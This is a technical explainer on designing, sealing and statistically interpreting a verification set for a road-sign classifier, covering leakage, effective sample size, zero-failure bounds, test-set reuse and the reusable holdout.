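Generator A must never have been trained on verification pictures, because it could pass on details of them to the classifier. If the developer trains A, they must do so after the split and only on the training drives. If A is a pretrained model, the developer has to find out whether its training data could have included the pictures. Few companies disclose their generators' full training data, so new, unpublished photographs are the safest choice. Generator B shouldn't have been trained on the verification pictures either, because its test images might then largely repeat them.

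The developer should then search for near-duplicates between the verification set and everything used in development, including the generated images. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a search that uses perceptual hashes, which turn each picture into a short string of bits that changes little with resizing or slight brightening. Someone should compare any two pictures whose strings are nearly identical.

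A hash can miss the same sign photographed from another angle, so the developer should also compare the pictures' locations and the features a neural network extracts from them. If the search finds a true copy, it's usually better to delete it from the training set than from the verification set. Most stop signs look alike, so a developer who deleted every verification picture resembling a training picture would be left with an unusually difficult test.

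Someone outside the development team should then store the verification set, record a checksum that would reveal any later change to the files, and log every access. Before anyone runs the model, the team should write down:

- which version of the model it will test
- how it will score each answer, including signs that are too damaged to read
- which measures it will report for each group of pictures
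- what result would count as a pass

If the team chose the measures afterwards, it could pick the ones on which the model happened to do well.

### Reporting four results

The verification set should include ordinary pictures and a separate group of difficult real ones, such as signs in fog or seen through a dirty windscreen. The developer should define "difficult" by the conditions, not by which pictures an earlier model got wrong. The FDA makes the same distinction for medical scans. Companies may add more cases that are hard for doctors, but should not select cases by how the software performed on them.

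The table shows invented results for 1,000 ordinary pictures, ten transformed copies of each, and 100 difficult pictures.

| Group | Number | Accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 1,000 | 98% | Accuracy on new pictures like the training data |
| Covered changes | 5,000 | 97% | Robustness to changes used in training |
| Withheld changes, including generator B | 5,000 | 80% | Robustness to unfamiliar artificial changes |
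| Real difficult pictures | 100 | 62% | Accuracy in the difficult conditions collected |

The overall accuracy is 89.1%, but it depends mostly on how many transformed copies the tester made. Doubling the covered copies would raise it to 91.6% without any improvement in the model. The last row is most relevant to driving in bad weather, but its pictures make up less than 1% of the total.

Transformed or simulated pictures can't replace that last row. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest adding simulated scenes with dangerous shadows to a test set, as evidence that a system meets its safety requirements. Such scenes can reveal failures, but passing them shows only that the system handles the simulator's shadows.

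No set of this size can cover every situation. A similar example in the AMLAS guidance has 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Covering each one once would take almost 17 times as many ordinary pictures as this set has. The developer has to decide in advance which combinations matter most and record which ones the set leaves out.

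AMLAS calls for verification data designed to break the model in realistic ways, so estimating the failure rate in normal use requires a separate random sample. The FDA suggests reporting results from both a set enriched with difficult cases and a set of consecutive cases at each site. For road signs, the consecutive cases could be every sign the car passes on a random selection of drives.

### How much information transformed copies add

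Ten transformed copies of 1,000 pictures give 10,000 results, but these are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. A classifier that misreads a faded sign will probably misread most copies of it. If each of n source images has m copies and the results for two copies of the same image have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With n = 1,000, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this is 10,000 / 5.5, or about 1,818. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 10,000 independent results.

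Making twenty copies of each picture would raise the effective sample size to only 1,905, and no number of copies could raise it above n/ρ = 2,000. Adding another 1,000 source images with ten copies each would double it from 1,818 to 3,636.

Pictures from the same drive may also have related results, since they share a camera, a region and often the weather. Suppose the 1,000 pictures come from 100 drives, ten from each, and the average results for two pictures from the same drive have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size falls from 1,818 to about 957. Testers don't need to know these correlations in advance. They can resample whole drives at random many times, recalculate the accuracy each time, and see how much it varies.

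Rules that count only frames can be misleading. In an example dataset requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues, a real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames. A camera recording 30 frames per second would collect that many in about 73 seconds, all on the same stretch of road. A useful requirement would also set a minimum number of drives and locations.

### What zero failures can show

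Passing every test doesn't prove that a model never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

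The trials have to be independent. If the 300 results came from ten copies each of 30 signs with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 55 and the limit would rise to roughly 5%. The more cautious approach of counting only the 30 signs gives a limit of 9.5%. The limit also applies only to the kind of input tested, so finding no failures on 300 pictures with artificial water drops would not establish a limit for real rain.

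A separate claim for each of the 43 types of sign would need many more pictures, 12,900 in total at 300 per type. Each limit would have a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 43 could easily be wrong. To keep the chance that any limit is wrong below 5%, the developer would need about 670 pictures of each type without a failure, or nearly 29,000 in total.

### What happens when developers reuse the set

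All these calculations assume that the developer did not use the verification set to choose the model. If the developer did, the chosen model's score is too high, just as it would be on a validation set used to pick the best of several equally good classifiers. Suppose 20 augmentation recipes all produce models with a true accuracy of 80%, and each model is tested on the same 2,000 pictures. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the models err independently, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors, or 1.7 points, above the true accuracy.

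The false gain is smaller when the models' errors overlap. If their scores have correlation r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5 it is 1.2 points, and at r = 0.8 it is about 0.75.

The damage can be much worse when developers use each score to decide what to try next. In an extreme case, a developer submits 200 sets of random guesses to a test with 2,000 pictures and two equally common classes. The best set will score about 53%. If the developer instead reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 200 sets on each picture, the combined answers will score about 60% on the test but still only 50% on new pictures.

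Few people would do this on purpose, but a long automated search, like the one in Chen and colleagues' safety-training experiments, can move toward it by repeatedly keeping whatever raises the score.

### A holdout that reveals less

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed the reusable holdout to let developers ask many questions about the same held-back data. The developers never see the data. Each time they submit a model, a program does the following:

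1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the held-back set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the accuracy on the held-back set, again with some noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a model scores 84% in training and 83% on the held-back set, the developer is given 84%, which reveals almost nothing about the held-back pictures. If a model scores 99% in training and 84% on the held-back set, the developer is given a figure near 84%. This shows that the model has overfitted, but the noise hides how any single picture affected the score.

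The method allows a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. This is a serious limitation for modern image classifiers, which often reach almost 100% accuracy on their training pictures, because nearly every question would count toward that limit. Comparing the held-back score with the score on a separate tuning set would help, at least until the developer overfitted to the tuning set too. The added noise also makes small improvements harder to detect, so the held-back set needs to be large.

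### Evidence from new versions of old test sets

In practice, reusing a test set has often done less harm than it could in theory. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2 and a matching new test set for CIFAR-10, after researchers had spent years comparing models on the original sets. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2.

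Reuse doesn't seem to have caused most of that drop. Each point of improvement on the old test sets came with more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the ImageNet drop to noise in how Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of the new pictures to the old. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

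These results are consistent with the small amount of overfitting found in Kaggle competitions. But these studies mainly cover people who used test scores to compare models, not developers who trained on test items or ran automated searches against the test set. They also use large public test sets, such as ImageNet's 50,000 images. A private set of 100 difficult images is much easier to overfit.

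For the road-sign classifier, keeping training and verification locations separate may matter more than checking the verification score only once. Shared locations can inflate every score from the start, whereas checking the overall score a few times usually inflates it by at most a point or two if the set is reasonably large.

### When the verification set reveals a failure

Suppose the classifier correctly classifies only 62 of the 100 difficult pictures and often mistakes one speed limit for another in heavy rain. Ignoring these errors would waste the most useful result of the test and could be dangerous. But after the model is retrained on those pictures, they can no longer serve as an independent test of its performance in heavy rain.

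One solution is to move the whole set into development and draw a new one. The developers can then examine every error and train on the pictures. This requires another round of driving, labelling and checking for duplicates, and the release may have to wait until it rains. The new set may also be easier or harder than the old one, so the team should run both the old and the new model on it. If the old model scored 62% on the first 100 difficult pictures and the new model scored 70% on a different 100, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too large to establish an improvement.

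Alternatively, the testers can keep the set sealed and release only totals. This protects the set well, because developers who are told only that the model failed have to find the problem with their own pictures. If the developers may make up to five attempts, stopping at the first pass, and want to claim a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, each attempt has to pass at 99% confidence. That takes 459 independent pictures without a failure, instead of about 300 for a single attempt.

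More informative reports require more test pictures. If the testers also named which of the four groups had failed, there would be 15 possible failure reports after each attempt. Over five attempts, the developers could submit any of 54,241 different models, depending on the reports they received. Covering all of them would take about 1,400 pictures without a failure. Knowing where to look may justify the extra pictures, but the calculation holds only if the testers reveal nothing else, such as that the problem is speed limits in the rain.

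The developer could instead prepare two sealed sets at the start, use the first to find and fix failures, and then test the new model once on the second. This avoids a delay, but the developer has to pay for both sets in advance or make each one smaller. Splitting 2,000 pictures into two sets of 1,000 would raise the standard error at 90% accuracy from 0.67 to 0.95 percentage points. If the second set also reveals a failure, the developer will need another new set to verify the fix. The two sets need to come from separate drives and places, and they may still miss the same conditions if the same team collected them in the same season.

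| Approach | What developers learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move the set into development and draw a new one | Every error | New collection and a delay |
| Release only totals | Whether the model passed, and perhaps which group failed | Slower diagnosis, and more pictures needed for each further attempt |
| Keep a second sealed set | Every error in the first set | Two sets to collect, with only one spare test |

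For a serious failure such as misread speed limits, the developers need the details, so it is usually best to give them the first set and test the repaired model on a second. The second set must include new signs in heavy rain, because reading the original 100 pictures correctly would not show that the repair works on others. For a smaller shortfall, it may be enough to give the developers only the total.

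A developer who regularly releases new versions needs a steady supply of verification images. The FDA discourages reusing test data. For companies that do reuse it, the agency recommends drawing each test set at random from a growing collection, retiring outdated cases, and setting a small fixed limit on how often they use any case. It also recommends keeping an access log and allowing only summary results to leave the assessment team.

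The FDA also asks for separate scores on reused and new cases. If a model does clearly better on the reused ones, the developers may have tuned it to them. With 1,000 independent pictures in each group and 90% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so this check would often miss a false gain of 1 or 2 points.
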